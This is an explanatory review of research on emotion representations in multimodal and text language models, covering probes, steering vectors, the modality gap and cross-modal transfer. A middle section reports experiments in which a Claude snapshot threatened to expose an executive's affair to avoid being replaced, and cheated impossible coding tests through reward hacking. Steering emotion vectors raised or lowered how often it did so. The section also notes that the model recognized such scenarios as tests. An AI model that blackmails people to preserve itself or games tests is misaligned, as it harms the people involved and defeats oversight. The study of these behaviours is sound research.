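# Emotion representations in multimodal language models: are they shared across text, audio and images?

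## How text, sound and pictures enter one model, and what "shared" can mean

A multimodal language model accepts text and at least one other kind of input, such as pictures or sound. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that accepts text, audio and images is called omni-modal. An omni-modal model can recognize sadness in a written story, in a tone of voice and in a photograph of a face. It might use one internal representation of sadness that all three inputs activate, or three separate representations that lead it to output the same word. Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from 2026 preprints on open models with roughly 4 to 27 billion parameters.

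In this literature, a model "represents" sadness if it encodes the concept, meaning that something inside the model varies reliably with the presence of sadness in the input. Models can represent Paris or the past tense in the same way. Such a representation does not show whether the model feels anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they also caution that the "functional emotions" they describe do not imply any subjective experience.

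### From a sentence, a voice and a face to one sequence

Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, is a useful example because many of the experiments use its 7-billion-parameter version. Suppose it receives three inputs: the sentence "My sister moved away and the house is quiet", a three-second recording of someone saying "the keys are on the table" in a low, slow voice, and a photograph of a tearful face, 224 pixels on each side. The team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how each input enters the model.

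A tokenizer splits the sentence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 151,643 entries. A lookup table then replaces each piece with a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The result is perhaps a dozen vectors.

Sound has no vocabulary to look up, so the software first converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy falls into each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A separate neural network, the audio encoder, turns this chart into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, so three seconds yield about 75. In this clip, only the delivery conveys sadness. If the speaker had said "my sister moved away" instead, the words would have conveyed it too, and an experimenter could not have told whether the model responded to the voice or to the words.

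A vision encoder of about 675 million parameters processes the photograph. It cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 squares for this photograph. A small network then merges each block of four neighbouring squares into one vector, leaving 64 vectors.

An adapter (also called a "connector" or "projector") maps the encoder outputs into vectors of the same length as the text vectors, so that the language model can use them. All three inputs can then form one sequence, with codes that mark time for the sound and row and column for the picture. The language model, which the Qwen team calls the Thinker, processes the sequence and produces text. A second component, the Talker, turns the Thinker's text and internal vectors into speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division, so the outline still fits the current generation of this family.

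The first stage of training gives a reason to expect sharing. The Thinker began as Qwen2.5, a text model, which the Qwen team froze while training only the encoders and adapters on sound-text and picture-text pairs. An adapter does well at this stage if it turns a sad face into vectors that the frozen model can already handle, and that model had learned about sadness from text alone. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) argues more generally that language models learn a common space in their intermediate layers, where inputs with similar meaning lie close together whatever their language or modality. But in the second stage the team unfroze everything and trained on another 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio and 100 billion of video with sound. This training rewards correct output, whether or not the model processes a sad face and a sad sentence in the same way.

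### The residual stream

The Thinker has 28 layers. At each position in the sequence, every layer computes something and adds it to the vector already there. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, write the step as

h(next layer) = h + a + m

where h is the vector at one position, a is the contribution of attention, which can bring in information from earlier positions, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network that works on this position alone. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. By the last layer the activation at the final position determines the next word.

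If someone asks "What does this person feel?" after the photograph, attention has to carry information from the 64 picture positions to the position where the answer begins. Experimenters therefore have to choose which positions to examine. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the picture positions, while *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) uses the answer position. A model could represent its inputs separately at the picture positions and still combine them at the answer position, so studies that examine different positions can disagree without either being wrong.

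A model can carry text, sound and pictures in one stream of vectors and still represent them separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because the stream has so many dimensions, different components can write to separate subspaces (sets of directions) and never interact. Sadness from faces and sadness from sentences could therefore stay in separate subspaces through all 28 layers.

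### Two ways to describe an emotion

The experiments need emotion labels. One tradition uses categories, most often psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Xing and colleagues use these six because the existing labelled face datasets have them in common.

The other tradition describes emotions by dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited, and James Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on these two axes. Joy is pleasant and excited, while sadness is unpleasant and calm. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, so the two dimensions separate them poorly. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. Calm is not in Ekman's set, and including it means the five emotions cover all four quarters of the circle.

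The choice of labels affects how impressive a result is. Wang and colleagues use five emotions, two pleasant and three unpleasant. A classifier that could only tell pleasant from unpleasant, but did so perfectly, would have to guess within each group. It would be right 40 per cent of the time, twice the chance level of 20 per cent. So a score well above chance on five emotions can come from shared valence alone, with no common representation of anger as distinct from sadness.

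### Probes, emotion vectors and steering

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. For each emotion, the probe multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, then picks the emotion with the highest total. Success on examples left out of training shows that the activation carries information about the emotion that a weighted sum can extract. For probes, cross-modal transfer means training on one modality and testing on another, such as training on sentences and testing on faces.

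An emotion vector is more direct. The experimenter collects many sad examples, averages their activations at one layer, does the same for the other emotions, and subtracts the overall average:

v(sad) = μ(sad) − ⅙ [μ(anger) + μ(disgust) + μ(fear) + μ(happiness) + μ(sad) + μ(surprise)]

Here μ is the average activation. The subtraction removes what all the examples share, such as being stories or being photographs, and leaves what distinguishes the sad ones. Xing and colleagues then remove the main directions along which emotionally neutral inputs vary and scale the result to length 1, a procedure adapted from the work on Claude. Wang and colleagues subtract the average of neutral examples instead of the average over emotions. The result is a direction in the residual stream, and the method works equally well on stories, recordings or faces.

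Researchers compare two such directions using cosine similarity. They multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Identical directions score 1, opposite ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in magnitude, so 0.2 is much higher than random directions would usually give, though still far below the score for identical ones. But real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions, so chance similarities can be higher. Careful researchers therefore also shuffle the emotion labels and report how often the shuffled data match as well as the real data.

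Probes and cosines describe a model at rest, so to speak. Steering intervenes: while the model runs, the experimenter adds an emotion vector to the activations and observes whether the output changes. In the version of Xing and colleagues,

h → h + s · ρ · v

where v is the emotion vector at length 1, ρ is the average length of activations at that layer and s sets the strength. With their usual s of 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. Wang and colleagues use pushes of 12 per cent of the activation's length, usually at four layers together, so the strengths in different papers are not directly comparable. The measured effects differ too. Xing and colleagues record how far the probability of the injected emotion's name rises and how far its five rivals fall, whereas Wang and colleagues let the model write and have a separate classifier score the emotion of the text.

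Steering experiments need a random control because adding any vector half as long as the activation could disturb almost anything the model does. The control repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length. If the sadness vector makes the answer "sad" more likely and random vectors don't, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on the disturbance. Experiments on neurons, the single units of the feed-forward networks, need the same kind of control. Amplifying a hundred neurons that respond to sad voices proves little without comparing the result to that of amplifying a hundred random neurons.

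### The modality gap

Activations for different modalities tend to lie apart even when their meaning matches. Researchers call this systematic offset the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term in a study of CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for captions. Training pulls each image towards its own caption, but images and captions still ended up in separate regions. The paper traced this partly to the state of the two encoders before training and partly to the training objective.

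A toy model with three numbers per activation shows what such an offset does.

| Input | Text offset | Picture offset | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad sentence | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Happy sentence | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sad face | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Happy face | 0 | 5 | 1 |

On raw activations, the sad sentence looks almost identical to the happy sentence, with a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92, and almost unrelated to the sad face, with a cosine similarity of 1/26, or 0.04. Subtracting the average of the two sentences from each sentence, and the average of the two faces from each face, removes the offsets. The sad sentence and the sad face then both become (0, 0, −1), with a cosine of exactly 1, because mood was already represented the same way in both.

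Suppose the picture offset in the table also lowers the mood number by 3, so that the sad face scores −4 and the happy face −2. A probe trained on sentences, which sorts by whether mood is above or below zero, would classify every face as sad, even though the direction from sad to happy is still the same for both modalities. Now suppose instead that the mood of faces is stored in a fourth number that is zero for sentences. The two modalities would then share one stream but have separate representations of mood. Mood could be read from each, but the two emotion vectors would have a cosine of 0, and subtracting the averages wouldn't change that.

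Real language models show the gap. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) fed images, video, audio and text into frozen text models and found that each modality's vectors occupied their own narrow cone of directions and differed in length from those of other modalities. The modalities nevertheless relied on similar weights. For each dataset, they selected the most active weights, then measured the overlap between selections, with 1 meaning identical. Two sets of questions about pictures scored 0.69, and one of these sets scored 0.67 against a set of captioned sounds. The selections kept at least half of all weights, so two random ones would already score between 0.33 and 0.54. The informative result is the small drop in overlap when sound replaced pictures.

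Those models had updated their weights only on text. In three newer omni-modal models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, Cho and Park could still tell almost perfectly from the activation at the answer position whether the input had been a sound or a picture. But the directions that carried the model's answer were nearly at right angles to the one that separated the modalities, as mood is in the table. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in CLIP and related models. Directions active for only one modality accounted for the whole gap between modalities, and removing them closed it without harming performance. These results suggest that a model can have such a gap and still share content across modalities. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that there is no gap at the input in models that turn pictures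 or sounds into entries of the same vocabulary as text and look them all up in one embedding table, unlike in models with separate encoders and adapters.

### Four senses of "shared"

Claims that emotion representations are shared across modalities can mean at least four things, here in roughly increasing order of ambition.

1. Separate decodability: for each modality, some probe recovers the emotion from the activations. If no probe beat chance on new voice recordings, the claim would be false for audio.
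2. Cross-modal transfer: one probe works on several modalities. A text probe that fell to chance on faces, where a probe trained on faces succeeds, would count against it.
3. Matching arrangement: emotions stand in the same relations to each other, so that if fear lies closer to surprise than to happiness in text, it does so in faces as well. The refutation would be a pattern of similarities in one modality that predicts the pattern in the other no better than shuffled labels do.
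4. Common causal role: the same directions or neurons cause the same effects. This fails if a sadness vector from text shifts the interpretation of sentences but moves the interpretation of faces no further than a random control.

Emotion is easy to decode from each modality separately. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that stories can be sorted by emotion far above chance using only averages of fixed word vectors, with no language model processing the text. With pictures and sound, the encoder may also have already separated the emotions, and the probe may be detecting that separation whether or not the language model uses it.

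The list is only loosely ordered, because emotion representations can be shared in one of its senses but not another. A model could arrange its six emotion vectors for faces in the same way as those for text, but rotate the whole set into dimensions that text does not use. The arrangements would then match perfectly, but a probe trained on text would detect no emotion in a face. A probe can also transfer between modalities through valence alone, even when anger, fear and disgust are arranged differently relative to one another in each.

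Text and speech can also produce similarly arranged activations without having the same effect on a model's answers. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave speech models the same questions in writing and aloud. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the two versions produced activations with closely matching patterns of similarity. In the late layers, however, the model separated right answers from wrong ones differently for text and speech. On a set of reasoning puzzles, it scored 72.7 per cent from text and 59.9 per cent from speech. The questions were not about emotion, but a study that examined only the middle layers would miss such a difference in any subject.

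A probe can also find directions in a model's activations that predict its behavior but have little effect on it. Cho and Park found directions that predicted whether a model would answer differently for a sound and for a matching picture. Pushing activations along these directions barely changed the answers, no more than random pushes did, whereas equal pushes along the directions that carried the answer changed them substantially.

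Even when representations play the same causal role in two modalities, the model may use different components for each. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) located the components that vision-language models need for five tasks, one of which was to judge a scene as happy, sad or neutral from an image or its caption. On average, the image and text versions of a task shared only 18 per cent of their components. Yet performance barely suffered when the researchers swapped the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between versions. Only the components that process the image or caption itself were not interchangeable. A model could therefore use mostly different neurons for sad voices and sad faces and still have a single sadness vector that steers its answers about both.

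## Evidence from text alone: emotion vectors in language models

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the study of text whose method Xing and colleagues adapted for photographs. The study includes vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding some of these vectors to the model's activations changed how often it attempted blackmail or cheated on programming tasks. If a voice or a face activated the same vectors, it might influence such behavior too.

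### How the team extracted the vectors

For each emotion word, from "afraid" to "worthless", Claude itself wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence, for a total of about 205,000 stories. In each story, a character feels the emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

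The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed the vectors with the formula given earlier for v(sad), using 171 emotions instead of six.

Such a vector can pick up accidental features of the stories. If the angry stories happened to contain more dialogue than the rest, the "angry" vector would point partly towards dialogue. To reduce this problem, the team collected emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of their activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components to explain half of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector:

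v → v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − … − (v·p_K)p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the components, each of length 1, and v·p₁ measures how far v points along p₁. The remaining vector is at right angles to all the components. This step made the results less noisy, but the main findings also held without it.

The principal components of the 171 emotion vectors show how the model arranges emotions. The first accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, its correlation with valence is 0.81. The second component accounts for 15 per cent of the variance, and its correlation with arousal is 0.66. Together, the two components roughly reproduce Russell's circle of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they would expect a much simpler model of word meaning to show similar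 structure.

### Meaning or vocabulary

A story can suggest desperation without the word "desperate" by mentioning arrests, pawn shops and bounced checks. Elan Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* tests how well such vocabulary identifies an emotion, using averages of fixed word vectors. Another group generated the stories, which cover twelve emotions, from Anthropic's prompt. On topics left out of training, the word vectors picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. Using only the fixed vectors for the twelve emotion words, without training on any stories, gave 28 to 33 per cent. So being able to decode emotions from Claude's activations does not show that the model encodes more than which words tend to occur together.

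Other tests are harder to explain by vocabulary because they keep the words the same. In one, a user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and X rises from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' activation just before the reply changed with the dose. In a related prompt, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, most clearly where the reply begins. Averaged word vectors could hardly produce this pattern, because the model has to combine the number with the drug and the situation.

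### Whose emotion the vectors track

The "terrified" vector becomes more active even though the user in the second Tylenol prompt is cheerful, so the vectors do not simply track the speaker's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that they track the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to processing the current passage and predicting the words that follow.

The emotion a model represents can change within a few tokens. The team wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit a reply, such as a message from a user who has just lost a job without warning. Activations at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before the reply (0.11). The emotional content of the reply correlated more strongly with the activations just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). In all eight scenarios,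 the "loving" vector's activation rose just before the reply. After a photograph of a tearful face, the activations just before the answer might likewise represent the tone of a kind reply as well as, or instead of, the sadness of the face.

To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each one's emotion independently. They then computed vectors for the current speaker's emotion and for the other speaker's. The vector for a sad current speaker was nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the same held when neutral labels replaced "human" and "assistant". But the current-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. The original story vectors resembled the current-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker vectors.

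The two sets of vectors nevertheless had very similar internal arrangements, in that emotions close together in one set were also close together in the other. So within text, sets of emotion vectors can point in different directions and still have matching arrangements. For text and faces, this is so far only a hypothetical case.

The team also looked for an emotional state that persists while a character talks about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or discussed unrelated matters. It picked the correct hidden emotion from 15 options 76 per cent of the time. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of its training data. They found no convincing sign of a persistent state, although the model could still use attention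 to retrieve earlier emotions when needed.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. The emails show that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him. They used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released model recognized such scenarios as tests so readily that it did not attempt blackmail. The baseline blackmail rate of 22 per cent therefore does not describe the released model.

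Reward hacking means passing a test by a trick that defeats the test's purpose. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass by using a formula that would fail on other lists. The table shows the reward hacking rates with and without steering at strength 0.05, meaning that the added vector is 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

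| Intervention | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent as steering with the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. Over the same range, steering with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent.

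Results with other emotions suggest that the effect depends on which vector the researchers add. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so the rise is not a general effect of disturbing the model or of adding an unpleasant emotion. Adding "angry" raised the rate at first, but the rate fell at higher strengths because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and the model's reasoning then showed fewer moral reservations.

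Steering does not always show in the text. When steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat on the list task, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. But steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts.

The vectors also affected milder choices. The team had the model choose between activities from a set of 64, two at a time, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

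### Open models

Before the Anthropic study, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a consistent emotional structure in open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral families. They extracted the main directions in which activations varied across neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in different emotions. They then compared the results with eight collections of human writing, ranging from English tweets to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average activation for an emotion in the human texts pointed in much the same direction as the average for that emotion in the rewritten sentences, with cosine similarities averaging 0.83 to 0.94.

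Reichman and colleagues could also change which emotion a model attributed to a text. The models named the target emotion about 10 per cent of the time before the intervention and 79 to 91 per cent afterwards. The researchers intervened with a small network they had trained to make the models choose the target word. Its success shows that changing the activations can control the models' answers, but it is weaker evidence that the models ordinarily use these directions to identify emotions.

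*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is a closer replication. It applied the story method to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with the same 171 words but only nine stories per word. The correlation between the first component and human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude.

The two models reached these peaks at different depths. In Apertus the correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the network and passed 0.7 by layer 23 of 32. In Gemma it reached 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 and dropped to 0.14 one layer later. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors changed little at that point, so the model probably still represented valence, but some other contrast became the main axis. A study that measured both networks only at 38 per cent of their depth would have found a strong correlation with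 valence in Gemma and almost none in Apertus.

Arousal replicated less well, and the result depended on which model wrote the stories. The second component's correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma when Gemma wrote the stories, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model when Apertus wrote them. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to intensity, though they did not test this. Reichman and colleagues had also found a first axis that resembled valence, while arousal seemed to appear only on the fourth. The study of Apertus and Gemma did not include steering, so it supports Anthropic's findings about geometry but does not test the behavioral ones.

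*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions from each of six families. For each model, Jeong tabulated the similarities between 21 emotion vectors, then measured the agreement between tables by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tables put all pairs of emotions in the same order. Among the instruction-trained models of five families, every pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.92. The exception was Gemma-3 1B, whose base version had a correlation of only about 0.2 with every other model. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the text, and Jeong considers such comparisons unreliable for it.

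Within each of the five families, the base and instruction-trained versions agreed at 0.918 or higher, so the arrangement of emotion vectors largely exists before a model learns to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also concluded that Claude's emotion representations mostly come from its first stage of training, on human-written text. One of Jeong's five families is Qwen 2.5, the text family that Qwen2.5-Omni was built from, so an omni-modal model of this kind probably has organized emotion vectors before it receives any audio or images.

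In Jeong's results, two different models under one procedure can look more alike than one model under two procedures. He compared vectors taken while a model read passages with vectors taken while it wrote emotional text. The two arrangements agreed at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, with the procedure otherwise unchanged, reduced agreement to 0.22 and 0.53. Comparing stories with photographs requires changing at least the stimuli, and usually the token positions too. These changes could by themselves produce a weak match between text and images, so a strong match would be more informative.

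### Emotion concepts and emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled on those of humans influenced by an emotion and that arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model has subjective experience. They also do not claim that emotions have a special status in the model, since the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

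In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say that even "functional" is too strong a word. In their account, emotions serve both to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and to reorganize how the individual then processes information. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions until the danger passes.

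Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly meets the first condition, because its representations follow the emotional significance of a conversation. They object that a stable vector for each emotion is unlike what neuroscientists find in people, where instances of the same emotion produce variable patterns of brain activity. But the existence of a "fear" vector does not show that every instance of fear looks the same inside the model, because averaging over 1,200 stories yields a single vector however much the stories differ.

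Their second objection has more force. Sofroniew and colleagues measured what Claude wrote, preferred and did. Goldenberg and Gross argue that this shows only a change in output, such as any other feature of the context might cause, without the sustained shifts in attention and motivation that accompany human emotion. They would accept evidence of such shifts in a language model, and they do not require a body or conscious feeling. (They also attribute the rise in blackmail to 72 per cent to a combined push towards "desperate" and away from "calm", whereas the Anthropic team reports it for "desperate" alone.)

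The two sides interpret the findings similarly, although the word "functional" suggests a wider disagreement. Goldenberg and Gross describe Claude as a system that has learned to represent emotional concepts, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend a similar reading but add that these concepts influence behavior. Sharing across modalities requires only a concept, so a model could use one representation of sadness for sentences, voices and faces even if nothing in it worked like human sadness.

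### What text leaves open

These studies all used text to build and test their vectors. Reichman et al. and van der Ben et al. both propose multimodal models as a next step.

Voices and faces would also help test whether emotion vectors respond only to vocabulary. If a "sad" vector built from stories responded to a recording of "the keys are on the table" spoken sadly, the words could not explain the response. A photograph of a tearful face would offer a similar test. Xing and colleagues have compared vectors from stories with vectors from photographs in the same models.

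## Decoding tests: does a probe trained on one kind of input work on another?

If a probe trained only on voice recordings can also pick out sad sentences, the model probably encodes sadness in text at least partly as it does in speech. Neuroscientists use the same logic when they train a classifier on brain scans from one context and test it on scans from another to find out how abstract a representation is. *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015) reviews this work.

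A probe may fail to transfer to another kind of input even when a probe trained on that input works. In *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and neural networks process pictures, activations for drawings and for sketches both carried information about whether an object was natural or man-made. A classifier trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs worked on neither, so the information in drawings and sketches was in a different format from the information in photographs.

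### The test in Qwen2.5-Omni

Wang and colleagues ran the transfer test for emotion on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They assembled 375 samples, with 25 for each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) in each of three modalities. The test from audio to text has four steps.

1. Run the 125 audio clips through the model and average each clip's activations at one layer over all token positions. This step, called mean-pooling, turns the 75 or so vectors of a three-second recording into a single vector of 3,584 numbers.
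2. Rescale the averaged vectors by a procedure called whitening, using statistics from the audio clips alone.
3. Train a linear probe to name the emotion from the rescaled vectors.
4. Average the activations for the 125 texts in the same way, apply the rescaling from step 2 unchanged, and count how often the probe names the right emotion.

In symbols, the probe's answer for a text with averaged activation h is

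f(W(h − μ))

where μ is the average over the audio clips, W is the whitening transform and f is the probe. All three come from audio.

Whitening is necessary because a few directions in the residual stream vary far more than the rest. A simple classifier averages the training examples of each emotion and assigns a new example to the nearest average. Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first has a typical spread of 100 and no connection with emotion, while the second is −1 for sad examples and 1 for joyful ones. With 25 examples of each emotion, the two averages could easily differ by 30 on the first number by chance. That would outweigh the real difference of 2 on the second number, and the classifier would do little better than guess. Dividing each number by its spread shrinks the chance difference to 0.3 and leaves the real one at 2.

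Wang and colleagues first standardize each of the 3,584 numbers in this way and then remove the correlations between them. The nearest-average classifier scored only 0.24 to 0.40 on raw activations, where one or two directions dominated the averages of all five emotions, and above 0.90 after whitening. These scores measure how well the classifier separates the emotions, and the scores for transfer are much lower.

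The procedure also has drawbacks. The 125 samples can vary along at most 124 directions, so they can't be used to estimate the spread along most of the 3,584 dimensions. Whitening also magnifies directions along which the samples vary little, whether those directions carry emotion or noise. Step 4 subtracts the average of the audio clips from the texts, which leaves the modality gap in place and could lower the transfer scores, as in the toy example with the shifted mood number. Subtracting each modality's own average would have avoided this without using emotion labels from the second modality.

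### Transfer, valence and arousal

In all six directions, a probe trained on one modality scored above the chance level of 0.20 on another. Transfer into text was strongest, and the main text of the paper gives exact scores for those two directions. The right-hand column below shows what a classifier could score with no information about the input. For valence, this is 0.60 because three of the five emotions are unpleasant and a classifier could answer "unpleasant" every time. It is also 0.60 for arousal, since anger, fear and joy are all high-arousal emotions.

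| Test | Score | Score without information |
|---|---|---|
| Audio to text, five emotions | 0.558 | 0.20 |
| Image to text, five emotions | 0.568 | 0.20 |
| Valence alone | 0.853 | 0.60 |
| Arousal alone | 0.696 | 0.60 |
| Five emotions, with both axes removed | 0.176 | 0.20 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that valence and arousal, rather than separate categories, organize the shared structure, because the single-axis scores are far above 0.558. The comparison is uneven, because sorting samples into two groups is easier than sorting them into five. Valence did transfer well, but arousal scored only about ten points higher than always giving the same answer would.

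A rough calculation gives better support for their conclusion. It assumes that the single-axis scores also apply to transfer from audio to text and that errors fall evenly across the emotions. A classifier that detected valence with 85.3 per cent accuracy, and chose at random within the pleasant and unpleasant groups, would score 0.34 on the five emotions. Adding arousal at 69.6 per cent accuracy would raise this to 0.47 if the errors on the two axes were independent, or 0.56 if they overlapped as much as possible. It would still have to choose at random between anger and fear. The measured 0.558 is at the top of this range, so valence alone cannot explain the transfer, but the two axes together might explain nearly all of it.

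Consistent with this, transfer fell to chance when the researchers removed both the valence and arousal axes from the activations (last row of the table). The test therefore provides no evidence that the modalities share a representation that distinguishes anger from fear. It doesn't rule one out either, because 25 examples of each emotion per modality may be too few to detect it. In Claude's vectors for written stories, the two components that resembled valence and arousal accounted for 41 per cent of the variance. If the share is similar in Qwen's text representations, much of what distinguishes emotions in text did not transfer.

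Valence may transfer better than arousal partly because words express it more reliably. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared language models' representations of single words with human ratings, and the correlation for arousal peaked at 0.23. The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

On average, transfer into text was highest at the last of Qwen's 28 layers. In *From vision, sound, and language to shared representational geometry in multimodal LLMs*, a separate team (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model's representations of a television show's words, sound and pictures also became more alike in deeper layers.

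The organization by valence and arousal replicated only partly in Phi-4-Multimodal, which has a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. Joy was the one emotion whose direction replicated well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to joy being the only pleasant, high-arousal emotion in the set. That cannot be the whole explanation, because calm is likewise the only pleasant, low-arousal emotion and sadness the only unpleasant, low-arousal one. In a third model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the measurements of emotion geometry were unstable. The strongest evidence for transfer along these two axes therefore comes from one model.

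### How much of the loss comes from the modality

A probe can lose accuracy within the same modality because the new examples come from a different collection. Wang and colleagues measured this loss with two collections of English text: ISEAR, in which people describe situations that made them feel an emotion, and DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points when the probe moved between these collections, and by 26.1 points more when it moved between modalities.

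A change of dataset therefore explains less than half of the loss. The rest suggests that the model encodes much of an emotion in ways specific to the modality. But two collections of English text may resemble each other in content more than either resembles a set of recordings or photographs, so some of the 26.1 points may also come from differences between datasets. Xing and colleagues address this problem in their comparison of emotion vectors by using several sources each of text and images.

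It is also unclear why transfer was strongest into text. Wang and colleagues take it to mean that text carries the most readable part of the shared information, but their texts may have been the easiest test. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained separate emotion probes on texts with explicit emotion words and on clinical vignettes without them. In all six model variants, probes transferred better from the vignettes to the explicit texts than in the other direction. A probe trained on the explicit texts can rely on emotion words, which the vignettes lack, but one trained on the vignettes must use something that both contain. If Wang and colleagues' texts expressed emotion more plainly than their pictures and audio clips did, transfer would be strongest into text for the same reason.

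### What the probe might have learned instead

In *Cross-modal searchlight classification*, Nastase, Halchenko and colleagues (2016) call the transfer test a powerful tool for finding representations that do not depend on a single sense, but warn that it raises methodological problems that ordinary decoding does not.

With 125 examples and 3,584 numbers per example, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they have been shuffled. A high score on the training examples is therefore meaningless. The transfer test avoids this problem because the probe is trained on audio and not on any of the 125 texts. By ordinary sampling statistics, a score of 0.568 on 125 texts has a margin of error of about ±0.09, while guessing would rarely score above 0.27. Transfer into text is thus well above chance, but the difference between 0.558 and 0.568 is only about one text.

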